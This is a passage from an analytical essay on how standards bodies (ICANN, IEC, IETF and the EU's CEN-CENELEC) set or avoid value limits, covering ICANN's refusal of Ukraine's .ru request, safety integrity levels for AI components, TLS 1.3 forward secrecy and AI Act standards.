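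The dispute was about who could review papers, but it showed how quickly IEEE's standing in China could suffer when it appeared to act for Washington. A list of compulsory values from IEEE would invite the complaint that they were American values. A process that lets each culture supply its own values avoids this complaint, which is an advantage for a body that wants engineers from rival states in the same working group. But this can't be the original reason for the design of IEEE 7000, because Spiekermann had written the first draft two years before the dispute.

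## ICANN and the limits on judging content or states

Companies are free to ignore IEEE's standards, but ICANN can hold companies to its rules because nobody can run a generic domain such as .shop or .bank without its agreement. A rule about content or human rights would therefore have more force at ICANN than in any of the standards described so far. ICANN's bylaws keep out most such rules, although its contracts protect trademark owners and victims of online fraud.

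### What ICANN controls

The domain name system (DNS) turns names like example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. To look up example.org, a computer first gets the addresses of the servers responsible for .org from a root server, and those servers then point it to the ones responsible for example.org. Every root server uses a copy of the same file, the root zone, which lists all top-level domains, such as .org. ICANN manages the contents of that file.

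Companies called registries run the generic top-level domains, or gTLDs, and each signs a registry agreement with ICANN. Registrars, which sell names to the public, need ICANN's accreditation. ICANN can require a registry's contracts with registrars to include a clause that makes registrars impose a rule on their customers, so the rule can reach people who have never heard of ICANN. A registry that persistently breaks its agreement can lose the right to run its domain.

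For country-code domains such as .fr and .ru, ICANN mostly checks that a request to change an entry comes from the authorised party in that country. It takes the two-letter codes from an ISO list so that it doesn't have to decide what counts as a country. Jon Postel, who ran the system before ICANN existed, adopted that practice for the same reason.

ICANN can't delete a video or a web page. Disabling a domain name cuts off every page and e-mail address that uses it, but the files stay on their server.

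### The .xxx dispute

ICANN faced an early dispute over content in 2004, when a company called ICM Registry applied to run .xxx for pornography, with a separate body to set rules for the sites. ICANN's board agreed to negotiate a contract. In August 2005 the US Commerce Department, which then oversaw ICANN, asked for a delay after thousands of people wrote to object. Other governments also had doubts. The board rejected the application in 2007, partly because the contract might have drawn ICANN into supervising content.

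ICM took the case to an independent review panel. In 2010 a majority of the panel found that the board had reversed its earlier finding that ICM met the criteria, and so had not applied its policy neutrally. The board approved .xxx the following year, after a long legal fight. Its decisions had offended opponents of pornography and defenders of neutral rules in turn.

### What the 2016 bylaws allow

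Until 1 October 2016, ICANN managed the root under a contract with the US government. Lischewski (2022), in *More than Names and Numbers?*, attributes its end largely to distrust of the United States after Edward Snowden's surveillance disclosures. Without the contract, ICANN's own bylaws would be the main restraints on it, so their wording mattered a good deal.

ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) define its mission as the stable and secure operation of the internet's systems of unique identifiers, and forbid it to act outside that mission. Under section 1.1(c), ICANN may not "regulate (i.e., impose rules and restrictions on)" services that use domain names, or the content of those services, outside the mission's express scope. The bylaws make two exceptions. Nobody can challenge the contracts in force on 1 October 2016, or their renewals, for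 exceeding the mission, and ICANN may make agreements that include "public interest commitments" if they serve the mission.

ICANN's bylaws contain values and rank them. "Commitments" rank highest and bind ICANN consistently. They include maintaining a single, interoperable internet and applying policies neutrally, without singling out any party for unjustified treatment. "Core Values" rank lower. They guide decisions, and ICANN may weigh them against each other. Respect for human rights is a core value, and its wording limits it in several ways.

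| Wording of the core value | Effect |
|---|---|
| "within the scope of its Mission and other Core Values" | Human rights give ICANN no new tasks, and it may balance them against values such as competition and efficiency. |
| "as required by applicable law" | A right counts only where some law already obliges ICANN to respect it. |
| No obligation "beyond obligations found in applicable law" | Nobody can use the core value to argue for a new duty. |
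| No duty to enforce human rights obligations "against other parties" | ICANN need not act against a registry or a government that violates someone's rights. |

The phrase about applicable law resembles the one in ISO/IEC 42001, and the history of domain registration data shows how much ICANN's practice depends on that law. For years ICANN's contracts required registrars to publish the name, postal address and telephone number of people who registered domains. European data protection authorities objected, with little result, even though the right to privacy already existed. In May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply and introduced large fines, ICANN issued emergency rules that let registrars hide most of this data.

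### Who wanted more and who wanted less

A working group from across ICANN's community negotiated the new accountability rules. The board accepted that the bylaws should mention human rights, but the question of which human rights law applied to ICANN was left for a second stage, after US oversight ended. Observer Research Foundation's *Human rights catch up with ICANN* welcomed the agreement and warned that a commitment on paper was worth little without implementation.

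The bylaws also suspended the core value until the community and the board had approved a "framework of interpretation", evidently because the drafters worried about litigation. Until then, nobody could start a review of an ICANN decision solely because of the core value, and nobody could later use it to challenge decisions made before the framework took effect.

A subgroup finished the framework in 2017. ICANN's *Transmission letter to the CCWG-Accountability-WS2 for the final report* (2017) includes the text and a dissent. Brazil, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had asked for a stronger reference to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Those principles expect companies to respect human rights even where national law doesn't require it, and to try to prevent abuses linked to their business partners. If fully applied, they would have removed two of the limits in the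 bylaw. Other commenters wanted to rank human rights higher or to reopen discussion of the words "applicable law".

The subgroup replied that it had no mandate to change the bylaws and that the existing text carefully balanced different opinions. It added no new reference to the Guiding Principles. The letter does not identify who had resisted them. Representatives of Iran and Peru joined the three governments' dissent, which objected to both the outcome and the handling of their comments. Iran's support may have had more to do with procedure than with the principles. Iran's representative, Kavouss Arasteh, had worried in drafting notes kept by ICANN that the group would change the bylaw under the guise of interpreting it.

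Under the framework, ICANN should avoid violating human rights and should take them into account when it makes policy, which is more definite than the bylaw. But the framework also confirms that human rights treaties bind states, not ICANN. Only rights that applicable law requires are therefore relevant to the core value, and these vary by jurisdiction. ICANN may consider other rights if it wishes, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights "can guide" it. When core values conflict, ICANN must balance them case by case, and the result may not violate a Commitment. Neutrality would probably prevail if respecting a right required treating one country's domain differently.

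The board adopted the framework on 7 November 2019. A month earlier, the Centre for Internet and Society's *Designing a human rights impact assessment for ICANN's policy development processes* had pointed out that the core value was still inactive nearly three years after its adoption. ICANN says it finished implementing the recommendation on 5 May 2022. That day it published a web page collecting documents on human rights, but the community groups that write domain policy still had to set up their own ways of checking the policy's effects. ICANN had also commissioned an outside assessment of its own effects on human rights, published in 2019, but this covered staffing, procurement, meetings and security, not whether its domain policies harmed people.

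### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister Mykhailo Fedorov wrote to ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby. Fedorov (2022) asked ICANN to

- revoke, permanently or temporarily, the domains .ru, .рф (its Cyrillic counterpart) and .su, the old Soviet code,
- help to revoke the security certificates of websites under those domains, and
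- shut down four root server sites in Moscow and St Petersburg.

He argued that this would hold back Russian propaganda and help people find reliable information elsewhere. He planned to ask RIPE NCC separately to withdraw the internet addresses of its Russian members.

Marby refused on 2 March, in a letter reproduced in OnlineDomain's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!* (2022). He expressed concern for Ukrainians and gave several reasons, some about what ICANN could do and others about what it should do. ICANN could not revoke security certificates because it does not issue them. On the root servers, he said only that independent operators maintain a widely distributed system. That answer was incomplete, because ICANN itself operates the root server whose address Fedorov listed for all four sites. Shutting down the copies at those sites would still have achieved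 little, since queries would have gone to copies elsewhere.

The most serious part of the request concerned the domains. Marby replied that globally agreed policies did not let ICANN disconnect a country's domain unilaterally, and that the system could not work if one country could decide by request what happened inside another. He said ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions and that punishing anyone was outside its mission, "regardless of the provocations". He added that Russians needed broad access to the internet to find other points of view.

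Deleting .ru from the root zone was technically possible, but it would have been a poorly targeted way to stop propaganda. Within about two days, as stored copies of the old entry expired, names ending in .ru would have stopped working for most people outside Russia. They would have lost access to independent newspapers, hospitals and millions of private e-mail addresses as well as government propaganda. The state broadcaster RT would have stayed online because its main site is at rt.com. Inside Russia, the government could have ordered network operators to use a different copy of the root zone that still included .ru.

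### Neutrality and its critics

Marby's argument about trust applies beyond Russia. Governments and network operators use ICANN's root zone because everyone else uses it, and no treaty forces them to. If ICANN deleted .ru for Ukraine, other governments would ask it to delete their own enemies' domains. Countries that feared being next would have a reason to build a separate root. The same name could then lead to different sites in different countries, or to nothing at all. Lischewski reports that one commentator thought compliance would have been "institutional suicide" for ICANN, and that others expected it to strengthen Russian calls for a UN-led international body, a demand also heard at the ITU.

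Nobody can test this prediction without running the risk, but it is plausible because Russia had already been working on a network that could function separately. ICANN's neutrality is also more fragile than it sounds. Like IEEE, ICANN is an American corporation and has to obey American sanctions law, so its refusal mattered partly because the US government did not order it to act.

One objection to ICANN's refusal is that refusing also has consequences. Ukraine's government had asked for help against Russia's invasion, and ICANN left Russia's domains as they were. In a message quoted in *UA asking ICANN to introduce sanctions* (Teelucksingh, 2022), Oksana Prykhodko wrote from Kyiv, under bombardment, that Ukraine's digital infrastructure had received no real support from ICANN or RIPE NCC. Within days, ICANN's board set aside $1 million for internet access in emergencies, starting with Ukraine,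 which was a way to help without judging Russia.

Lischewski thinks ICANN was prudent to refuse but finds neutrality alone an abstract and weak justification. In her view, governments tend to ask who took a decision and whom they represented, while the internet community asks whether the institution was independent and the network kept working. To satisfy both, she would involve more groups more deeply in politically sensitive decisions. That might make a refusal easier to accept, but it would be hard to do in the two days Marby took to reply.

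The critics are right that ICANN made a choice. Its bylaws put a single internet and equal treatment above human rights, and Marby acted accordingly. This still differed from a committee leaving a limit blank, because ICANN had a firm rule and followed it under heavy pressure.

 

### The 2024 decision on content

Two years later the board applied the ban on regulating content to promises that registries wanted to make. ICANN was preparing a new round of applications for generic domains, and its policy council had recommended letting applicants add "registry voluntary commitments" (RVCs) to their contracts. An applicant might use one to satisfy a government that objected to its domain. Some RVCs would restrict what websites could show.

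On 8 June 2024, in Kigali, the board resolved to exclude from the new contracts "any RVCs and other comparable registry commitments that restrict content in gTLDs". Fourteen directors voted in favour and one abstained, according to ICANN's *Preliminary Report* (2024).

The legal worry was that someone would successfully challenge a contract clause about website content as outside ICANN's mission, which could damage other contracts in the same round. Supporters of the commitments reasonably replied that the registry would be volunteering and that the bylaws allow public interest commitments. The board answered that those commitments must still serve the mission, and that a promise about website content would rarely be necessary for a stable and secure DNS.

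To get around this problem, the policy working group had suggested that an outside monitor judge the content and that ICANN act only if the registry ignored the monitor. The board rejected this because ICANN would still have put the restriction in the contract and would still punish any breach. The board drew an analogy with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from using private parties for censorship it could not lawfully carry out itself.

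ICANN could have amended the bylaws instead, but the groups it consulted generally opposed this, some because they wanted no content commitments at all and others because they thought the bylaws already permitted them. The text remained ambiguous, and the board chose the reading least likely to involve it in a dispute.

ICANN's *New gTLD Program 2026 Round Implementation Status Update* (2026) set the application window for 30 April to 12 August 2026. Under ICANN's *New gTLD Program Applicant Guidebook*, a voluntary commitment must state what the registry "must" do, in terms objective enough to measure, and must not put ICANN in the position of enforcing a restriction on content. The guidebook defines content as the substance of a message, as distinct from how, when and by whom it is delivered. For an invented domain, .homework, the test would probably work like this:

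| Proposed commitment | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "Only schools and qualified teachers may register names." | Accepted, because it concerns who may register |
| "The registry must answer every complaint within two working days." | Accepted, because it concerns procedure |
| "No website may show gambling or violence." | Rejected, because it restricts content |

If a government objected to .homework because children might see gambling there, the applicant could limit registration to schools. It could also ban gambling in its own policies or sign a separate agreement with the government, but ICANN would not enforce either. If an application needs a commitment to overcome an objection and ICANN rejects that commitment, the application can't proceed.

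### Where ICANN does enforce substance

Every registry agreement in the 2026 round nevertheless includes a substantive clause. The registry must make registrars prohibit their customers from distributing malware and engaging in phishing, piracy, trademark or copyright infringement, fraud, counterfeiting and other illegal activity, with consequences that include suspension of the domain name. Registries must also check periodically for technical abuse and keep statistics on it. Domains in sensitive fields carry extra duties. The registry for a domain like .sucks must publish policies to minimise bullying, and customers of a domain like .bet must declare that they hold any licence they need.

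Some of this fits ICANN's mission easily. Phishing and malware exploit the DNS itself, and engineers can often detect them without judging anyone's opinions. Trademark disputes are often about the domain name, which ICANN coordinates. Since 1999, a trademark owner has been able to win a name from someone who registered it in bad faith, without going to court.

Piracy is harder to explain, because a pirated film is content. The clause avoids part of the difficulty because ICANN can check that the prohibition appears in the contracts without deciding whether a particular film is pirated. But the board reasoned in 2024 that putting a restriction into a contract could itself amount to regulating content, and the piracy clause seems open to the same objection.

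It probably survived more because of its history than its logic. Governments pressed for these safeguards in the 2012 round, before the present bylaws existed, and trademark owners have their own constituency within ICANN. Most countries already prohibit fraud, counterfeiting and copyright infringement, so ICANN did not have to decide what counts as wrong, and neither did ISO for the labour provisions of ISO 26000.

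The drawback of relying on existing law is that the clause covers any activity "contrary to applicable law", whatever that law prohibits. In a country where criticising the president is a crime, a registrar that suspends a critic's domain can cite the same clause that protects a film studio, and the human rights core value does not oblige ICANN to intervene.

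## Standards that do set firm limits: machine safety and internet encryption

ICANN could prohibit fraud and counterfeiting in its contracts because most countries had already banned them. Engineers have also set firm limits. The IEC's main standard for safety systems sets a maximum rate of dangerous failure for each grade of system. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) removed an encryption method that let anyone with a server's key read old traffic, even though banks asked to keep it. Both cases suggest that standards bodies can agree on substance, but in the IEC's case someone outside the committee still makes the hardest choice.

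### What a safety integrity level fixes

IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that keep dangerous equipment from hurting people, a field called functional safety. Each system performs one or more safety functions. On a metal press, for example, a light curtain stops the machine when a hand breaks the beam. The standard grades such functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that work continuously or very often, the levels are:

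| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures, if the function runs non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Only dangerous failures count, such as a light curtain failing to detect a hand. Stopping the press for no reason is a nuisance and does not count. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the Copenhagen metro, where the equipment that keeps trains off conflicting routes is at level 4 and door control is at level 3.

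These are performance requirements, and a product can fail them. Hardware wears out at random, so engineers can measure how often a component fails. But a software fault is a design mistake, which causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that developers therefore meet a level in software by applying more rigorous techniques, not by measuring failures. So even a SIL 4 claim for conventional software rests largely on process requirements.

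### Choosing a level for a press

Suppose a press runs 2,000 hours a year and its operator reaches into it constantly. Engineers estimate that if the light curtain fails dangerously, there is a one in ten chance that the operator loses a hand before anyone notices the fault. The company also has to decide how often it will tolerate a lost hand. The curtain's highest acceptable failure rate is then

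tolerable injuries per year / (hours per year × chance of injury per failure)

If the company tolerates one lost hand in 10,000 years of operation, this comes to 0.0001 / (2,000 × 0.1), or 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. Other choices give other levels:

| Lost hands tolerated | Highest failure rate per hour | Level |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 press-years | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| One in 10,000 press-years | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
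| One in 100,000 press-years | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |

IEC 62061, the related standard for machinery, uses only these three levels. According to Pilz's *IEC 62061– Safety integrity level (SIL)*, the curtain's failure rate must not exceed the threshold in the safety specification.

Engineers can check the running hours and test their estimate of the one in ten chance, but they can't measure how many lost hands are tolerable. A company that owned 10,000 of these presses and chose the middle row would be accepting about one lost hand a year.

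Many designers use a points system instead of doing this calculation. They give points for how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is and whether someone could get out of the way, and a matrix converts the points into a level. Whoever drew up the matrix has already judged what injuries are tolerable. Fitting such a tool to a risk target is called calibration, and the guidance for process plants from IEC (2016) covers how to do it and who should sit on the assessment team.

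IEC 61508 defines tolerable risk by the current values of society but doesn't put a figure on it. Part 5, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), gives several example methods for choosing a level and says the choice of method depends on the sector and the circumstances. According to a white paper by ABB, an equipment supplier, the end user or operator sets the target and the supplier designs to it. For a mass-produced machine, the manufacturer usually has to set the target, often with help from a standard for that type of machine. Regulators sometimes narrow the choice. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in 2001 that workers should not normally face more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year from their work, or members of the public more than 1 in 10,000 from a risk that others impose on them.

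Even the principles for setting a figure differ. Under a principle common in Britain, a company reduces the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. French railways have traditionally required a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. A German approach limits how much a new technology may add to the death rate of the healthiest age group. A new railway could pass the French test but fail the German one if the railway it replaced was unusually dangerous.

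IEC has therefore standardised the scale and left the choice of level to others. This still constrains companies more than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a hiring company define "acceptable" in its own terms. SIL 2 means the same thing in every tender and court case, and a manufacturer that picked SIL 1 for the press would have to defend that choice after an accident. Functional safety defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, so the scale does not cover a model that wrongly rejects older job applicants.

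### Components that learn

Machine learning fits badly into this scheme. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train maker Alstom, report that developers of AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy. A model that checks one camera image a second and is right 99 per cent of the time makes 36 mistakes an hour. Even if only one mistake in a million were dangerous, that would be 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, too many for SIL 1. This is why railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical functions, such as detecting an obstacle on the track.

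ISO and IEC address functional safety for AI systems in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report whose text is also the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Under the report, a system needs the same level of safety whether or not it uses AI. The evidence for that safety does change with AI, and the report sorts AI components into three classes by how much evidence engineers can get.

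| Class | Can engineers show that the component is safe enough? | Use in a safety function |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional safety standards | Possible under those standards |
| II | Partly, and further methods can fill the gap | Possible with extra requirements |
| III | No known method is enough | No suitable approach known when the report came out |

A simple model whose parameters an engineer has set by hand may belong to class I. Deep neural networks are more likely to belong to class II or III. The extra methods for class II include checking that the test data cover every identified hazard, and training several networks independently so they are less likely to make the same mistake.

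Statistical testing can also help, but according to TR 5469, it can put an upper bound on a model's error rate only at a stated level of confidence, and only if the inputs in use resemble those in the tests. Demonstrating the very low rates in the SIL table would also take an enormous number of trials. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, adds that statistical evaluation of safety software is controversial, and that the techniques in IEC 61508 don't work on software whose internal operation nobody can analyse.

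It is more dependable to keep the model out of the safety function. Suppose a neural network steers a warehouse robot, and a separate laser scanner with conventional electronics cuts the power when a person comes within a metre. The scanner and its electronics need a safety integrity level, and their failure rates are known. The network can be wrong quite often without anyone getting hurt. This works only if a simple device can recognise the danger and the machine has a safe state. The robot is safe once it stops, but some machines, such as aircraft in flight, can't just stop.

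Alstom's engineers discuss another kind of evidence, a certificate for a single input x. It is a proof that no disturbance δ smaller than some size c changes the model's output:

f(x) = f(x + δ) whenever ‖δ‖ < c

If c is too small, the system can hand the decision to a slower method or a person. But the certificate proves only that the output is stable, so a model that has missed someone on the track could still miss them under every small disturbance.

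IEC 61508 ties tolerable risk to the values of society, but the newer TR 5469 ties it to "the current state of the art". This makes tolerable risk sound like a question for engineers. It could also lower the standard, since even the best available detector for some task may not be good enough. The guidance for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, avoids the question in another way. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the guidance assumes somebody has already translated acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but can hand control back to the driver.

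TR 5469 is only guidance, although Ladkin notes that courts consult even guidance to learn what the profession considers good practice. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will contain requirements. BSI reports that experts from SC 42 and IEC's functional safety subcommittee are writing it jointly. According to the scope in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, companies are to use the first part with existing functional safety standards, so the numbers should still come from the SIL table. Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, wrote that the group is moving toward functional safety management, with control of requirements and versions and solid proof that the concept is valid. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at a sensor manufacturer, expects that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to justify taking the risk,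 but that people might one day have to justify not using it. The comment period on a committee draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

### The IETF refuses to design for wiretaps

In 1999, the IETF faced a question about privacy and had no table of numbers to help answer it. Some members of a working group on internet telephony asked whether their protocol should include features for wiretapping. Many countries' laws required telephone companies to provide these features, and some older telephone standards bodies had already included them in their standards. The IETF's leaders put the question to everyone in the organization. In *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*, they asked whether another body would do the work if the IETF refused, and whether the IETF might at least do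 it more securely.

Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list on wiretapping, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. In a show of hands there, few people supported wiretapping features and many opposed them, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained. In May 2000 the IETF (2000) announced its policy, RFC 2804, that it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) said it took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong, because its members disagreed and nobody can tell whether an act is moral from the data on a wire. Its reasons for refusing to build wiretapping into its standards were about jurisdiction and engineering. Wiretapping laws differ from country to country, so an international standards body is the wrong place to meet their requirements. A wiretap also has to work without the sender noticing, so the designers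 can guarantee privacy only as long as nobody uses it. Even an unused wiretap makes the system less secure, because the added complexity gives attackers more openings. And people tend to use an effective tool for purposes its designers never intended.

This let people who thought governments had no right to wiretap support the same policy as people who only wanted simpler protocols. Police could still get intercepts after the refusal, but engineers did not have to build them into the shared protocols. Cisco later published its own design for lawful interception in the IETF's document series, and the IETF's steering group attached a note referring readers to the 2000 policy for an explanation of why such designs belong to individual vendors.

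### How a privacy commitment became a threat model

The 2000 policy dealt with targeted wiretaps. It didn't count random monitoring of a large population as wiretapping unless somebody then filtered the results to find particular people. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures showed that intelligence agencies were collecting internet traffic on a vast scale. The IETF discussed the disclosures that November and in May 2014 approved RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014).

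The argument depends on the document's technical definition of an attack as behaviour that, without the agreement of the people communicating, subverts their intent. Mass surveillance meets this definition whatever its motive, because a spy agency, an advertiser and a criminal can all use the same techniques, and a protocol can't block one while admitting another.

Security engineers already design against a threat model, a description of what an attacker can do. A typical one might assume that the attacker can read and alter every message on the network. The IETF added mass surveillance to the threats that designers must consider, which turned a political dispute into a familiar kind of engineering problem. Members of a working group can ask what a government that recorded all the traffic would learn, and how to make it learn less, without having to argue that people have a right to privacy.

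The definition of an attack still contains a value judgement, because it gives weight to the intentions of the people communicating and none to those of a government or employer who wants to listen. The French engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2014) recognised this in *RFC 7258 : Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, where he welcomed the RFC itself as excellent and "100 % politique".

RFC 7258 requires little of designers. If someone asks whether mass surveillance is relevant to a protocol, its designers need a good answer, and they must be able to justify their decisions. They don't have to add a section on the subject, and Farrell and Tschofenig accept that network operators need some monitoring to keep networks manageable. By itself, this is a process requirement similar to the checklist that ITU members couldn't agree on. It mattered because the IETF then applied it to the most widely used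 security protocol on the internet.

### The fight over TLS 1.3

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. In older versions, the two could agree on a secret by a method called RSA key transport. The browser generated the secret and encrypted it with the server's public key, and the server decrypted it with its private key. But anyone who recorded the traffic and obtained the private key, even years later, could decrypt every recorded session.

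The alternative is ephemeral Diffie–Hellman. The browser and the server each generate a new private number for every connection, exchange values calculated from those numbers, and use what they receive to calculate the same secret. Then they delete the private numbers. The server uses its long-term key only to prove its identity, so someone who steals that key later can't use it to decrypt previously recorded traffic, a property called forward secrecy.

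In 2014 the working group agreed to leave RSA key transport out of TLS 1.3. Two years later an association of large American financial firms asked it to reconsider. Banks loaded copies of their private keys onto monitoring equipment in their data centres, which they used to look for fraud, malware and faults. Forward secrecy would stop that equipment from decrypting traffic, and replacing it would be expensive. Network operators and equipment vendors had similar complaints. Some engineers proposed compromises, in which a server could reuse a fixed Diffie–Hellman key or, if the browser allowed it, pass session secrets to a third party.

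The banks had a reasonable case, since they wanted to inspect traffic on their own servers. Opponents answered that banks could keep using TLS 1.2 internally or collect the data at the server itself. They also argued that a mechanism for a bank's data centre would work equally well for a government that ordered websites to hand over keys. RFC 7258 had made the same point about motive. The banks therefore had to show that nobody else could misuse their exception. None of the proposals gained consensus, and the IETF published TLS 1.3 without them in August 2018.

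TLS 1.3 sets a firm limit that needs no inspector. It has no way to request RSA key transport, so a browser and a server that both follow it can't use the old method. The limit has a gap, though, because an ordinary browser will connect normally to a server that keeps reusing one Diffie–Hellman key. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, soon published a variant of TLS 1.3 that works this way. The IETF had admitted in 2014 that it doesn't control how people deploy its protocols.

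### Human rights as questions for protocol designers

Some participants wanted to go beyond privacy. In 2017, a group in the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's research counterpart, published RFC 8280, by Niels ten Oever and Corinne Cath. RFC 8280 connects features of protocols to rights such as free expression and non-discrimination. It includes questions for designers, for example whether a protocol makes it easier to block particular content or supports languages other than English. RFC 9620, by Gurshabad Grover and ten Oever, updated these guidelines in 2024.

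Both documents are informational and non-binding, and they represent the view of the research group rather than the consensus of the IETF. A working group can ignore every question in the guidelines and still publish its standard. The guidelines give reviewers a common vocabulary, which the ITU still lacked when its members argued over a checklist in January 2026, but they have not yet led to a decision like the one on TLS.

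Milton Mueller and Farzaneh Badiei, two scholars of internet governance, argued in 2019 that rights depend mainly on laws and political institutions, and that designers can't predict how people will use a protocol years later. Plenty of evidence supports them. Encrypting messages in transit doesn't stop a government from ordering a company to hand over the messages on its servers, and China's national firewall has blocked TLS 1.3 connections that hide the name of the website. Their argument is strongest for broad rights such as free expression, where a single protocol feature can help one person speak and another harass. It is weaker for forward secrecy, which doesn't create a right to privacy but does make old recordings of encrypted traffic useless to someone who steals a server's key, whatever the law allows.

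### Why these limits held

Both committees could describe the harm without first settling a moral question. An engineer can count injuries and measure how often a relay sticks. Anyone with the old RSA key can show that it decrypts a recorded session. Representatives of rival countries can agree on who is able to decrypt an e-mail even if they disagree about whether police should read it. Each committee also left its most divisive question to others. For the IEC, this was how many lost hands are too many, and for the IETF, it was when a state may spy.

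Powerful parties also enforced these limits. A manufacturer that ignores functional safety faces inspectors, insurers and injured workers' lawyers. The IETF has no such help from liability law, but browser makers depend on their users' trust and can update the software on billions of devices. When the main browsers dropped TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2020, websites that still relied on those versions had to upgrade or lose visitors.

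## The European attempt to put fundamental rights into AI standards

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies on technical standards to work out how companies should protect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. EU product laws have used standards for decades, mostly for physical safety. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the European Commission's research centre considers these standards unique among product standards of this kind because they include fundamental rights. The standards bodies can't say that rights are outside their mandate, as some delegations did at the ITU, because the Act is law and the Commission has asked for standards to support it. By early December 2026 they had finished one of the main standards. The draft that matters most for rights lets the company that provides the AI system decide how much harm is acceptable.

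### How a private standard acquires legal force

Since 1985 the EU has limited many of its product laws to "essential requirements", which state the results to achieve or the hazards to deal with, and has left the technical detail to standards. For AI, the Commission turned to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 European countries. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21. The method has five steps:

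1. The Commission issues a request that names the legal requirements the standards should cover.
2. Experts appointed by the national bodies write a draft.
3. The national bodies comment and vote on the draft in an enquiry, and normally vote again on the final text.
4. The Commission checks the approved text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard with legal effect.
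5. From then on, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

This presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the regulator, who must show that a company following the standard has broken the law, as the European Commission explains in its guidance on AI standards. A company may demonstrate compliance in another way, but it must then persuade the regulator that its method is good enough. The presumption is especially valuable under the AI Act because Article 43 lets providers of most high-risk systems, including hiring software, assess their own conformity.

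The Act bans a few uses of AI outright, and those bans don't depend on standards. Its requirements are less definite for high-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until what remains is "acceptable", and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Neither article gives an error rate or says how differently a system may treat two groups of people. The legislature left those questions for later, and the standards were the obvious place to answer them.

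### The ten subjects and the trouble with ISO's texts

The Commission made its request, known as M/593, in May 2023, before the Act was final. It issued an amended version, M/613, in June 2025. The request covers ten subjects:

- risk management,
- the quality and governance of datasets,
- record keeping through logs,
- transparency for users,
- human oversight,
- accuracy,
- robustness,
- cybersecurity,
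- quality management, including monitoring after sale, and
- conformity assessment.

JTC 21 could draw on existing ISO and IEC standards, which European bodies prefer to adopt where they fit. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, explained that many of the international AI standards do not fit, mainly because they tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects individuals.

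The two approaches can rank the same risk very differently. A firm that sells hiring software might consider the unfair rejection of older applicants a small risk to itself, because few of them will find out and fewer will sue, but the rejected applicant loses a job. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to examine effects on individuals, but the company weighs them by its own criteria. The European Commission ruled that standard unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system.

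The JRC also objected that international standards focus on how an organisation behaves, whereas the Act regulates products. Many modern systems, including those based on generative AI, fall outside existing international standards. And a document that contains only guidance can't support a presumption of conformity, which rules out texts like ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment.

Before JTC 21 had finished a draft, the JRC, the Commission's in-house science service, expected providers to set many accuracy thresholds themselves. It accepted that a standard might be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and wanted rules requiring providers to show that the thresholds they chose were appropriate.

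### What the drafts fix and what they leave to the provider

The first standard to reach a vote was on quality management. ISO 9001, the general standard on the subject, includes meeting customers' expectations in its definition of quality. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), instead defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, so an unlawful product falls short even if it satisfies customers. A note adds that quality in this sense includes the protection those requirements give to health, safety and fundamental rights.

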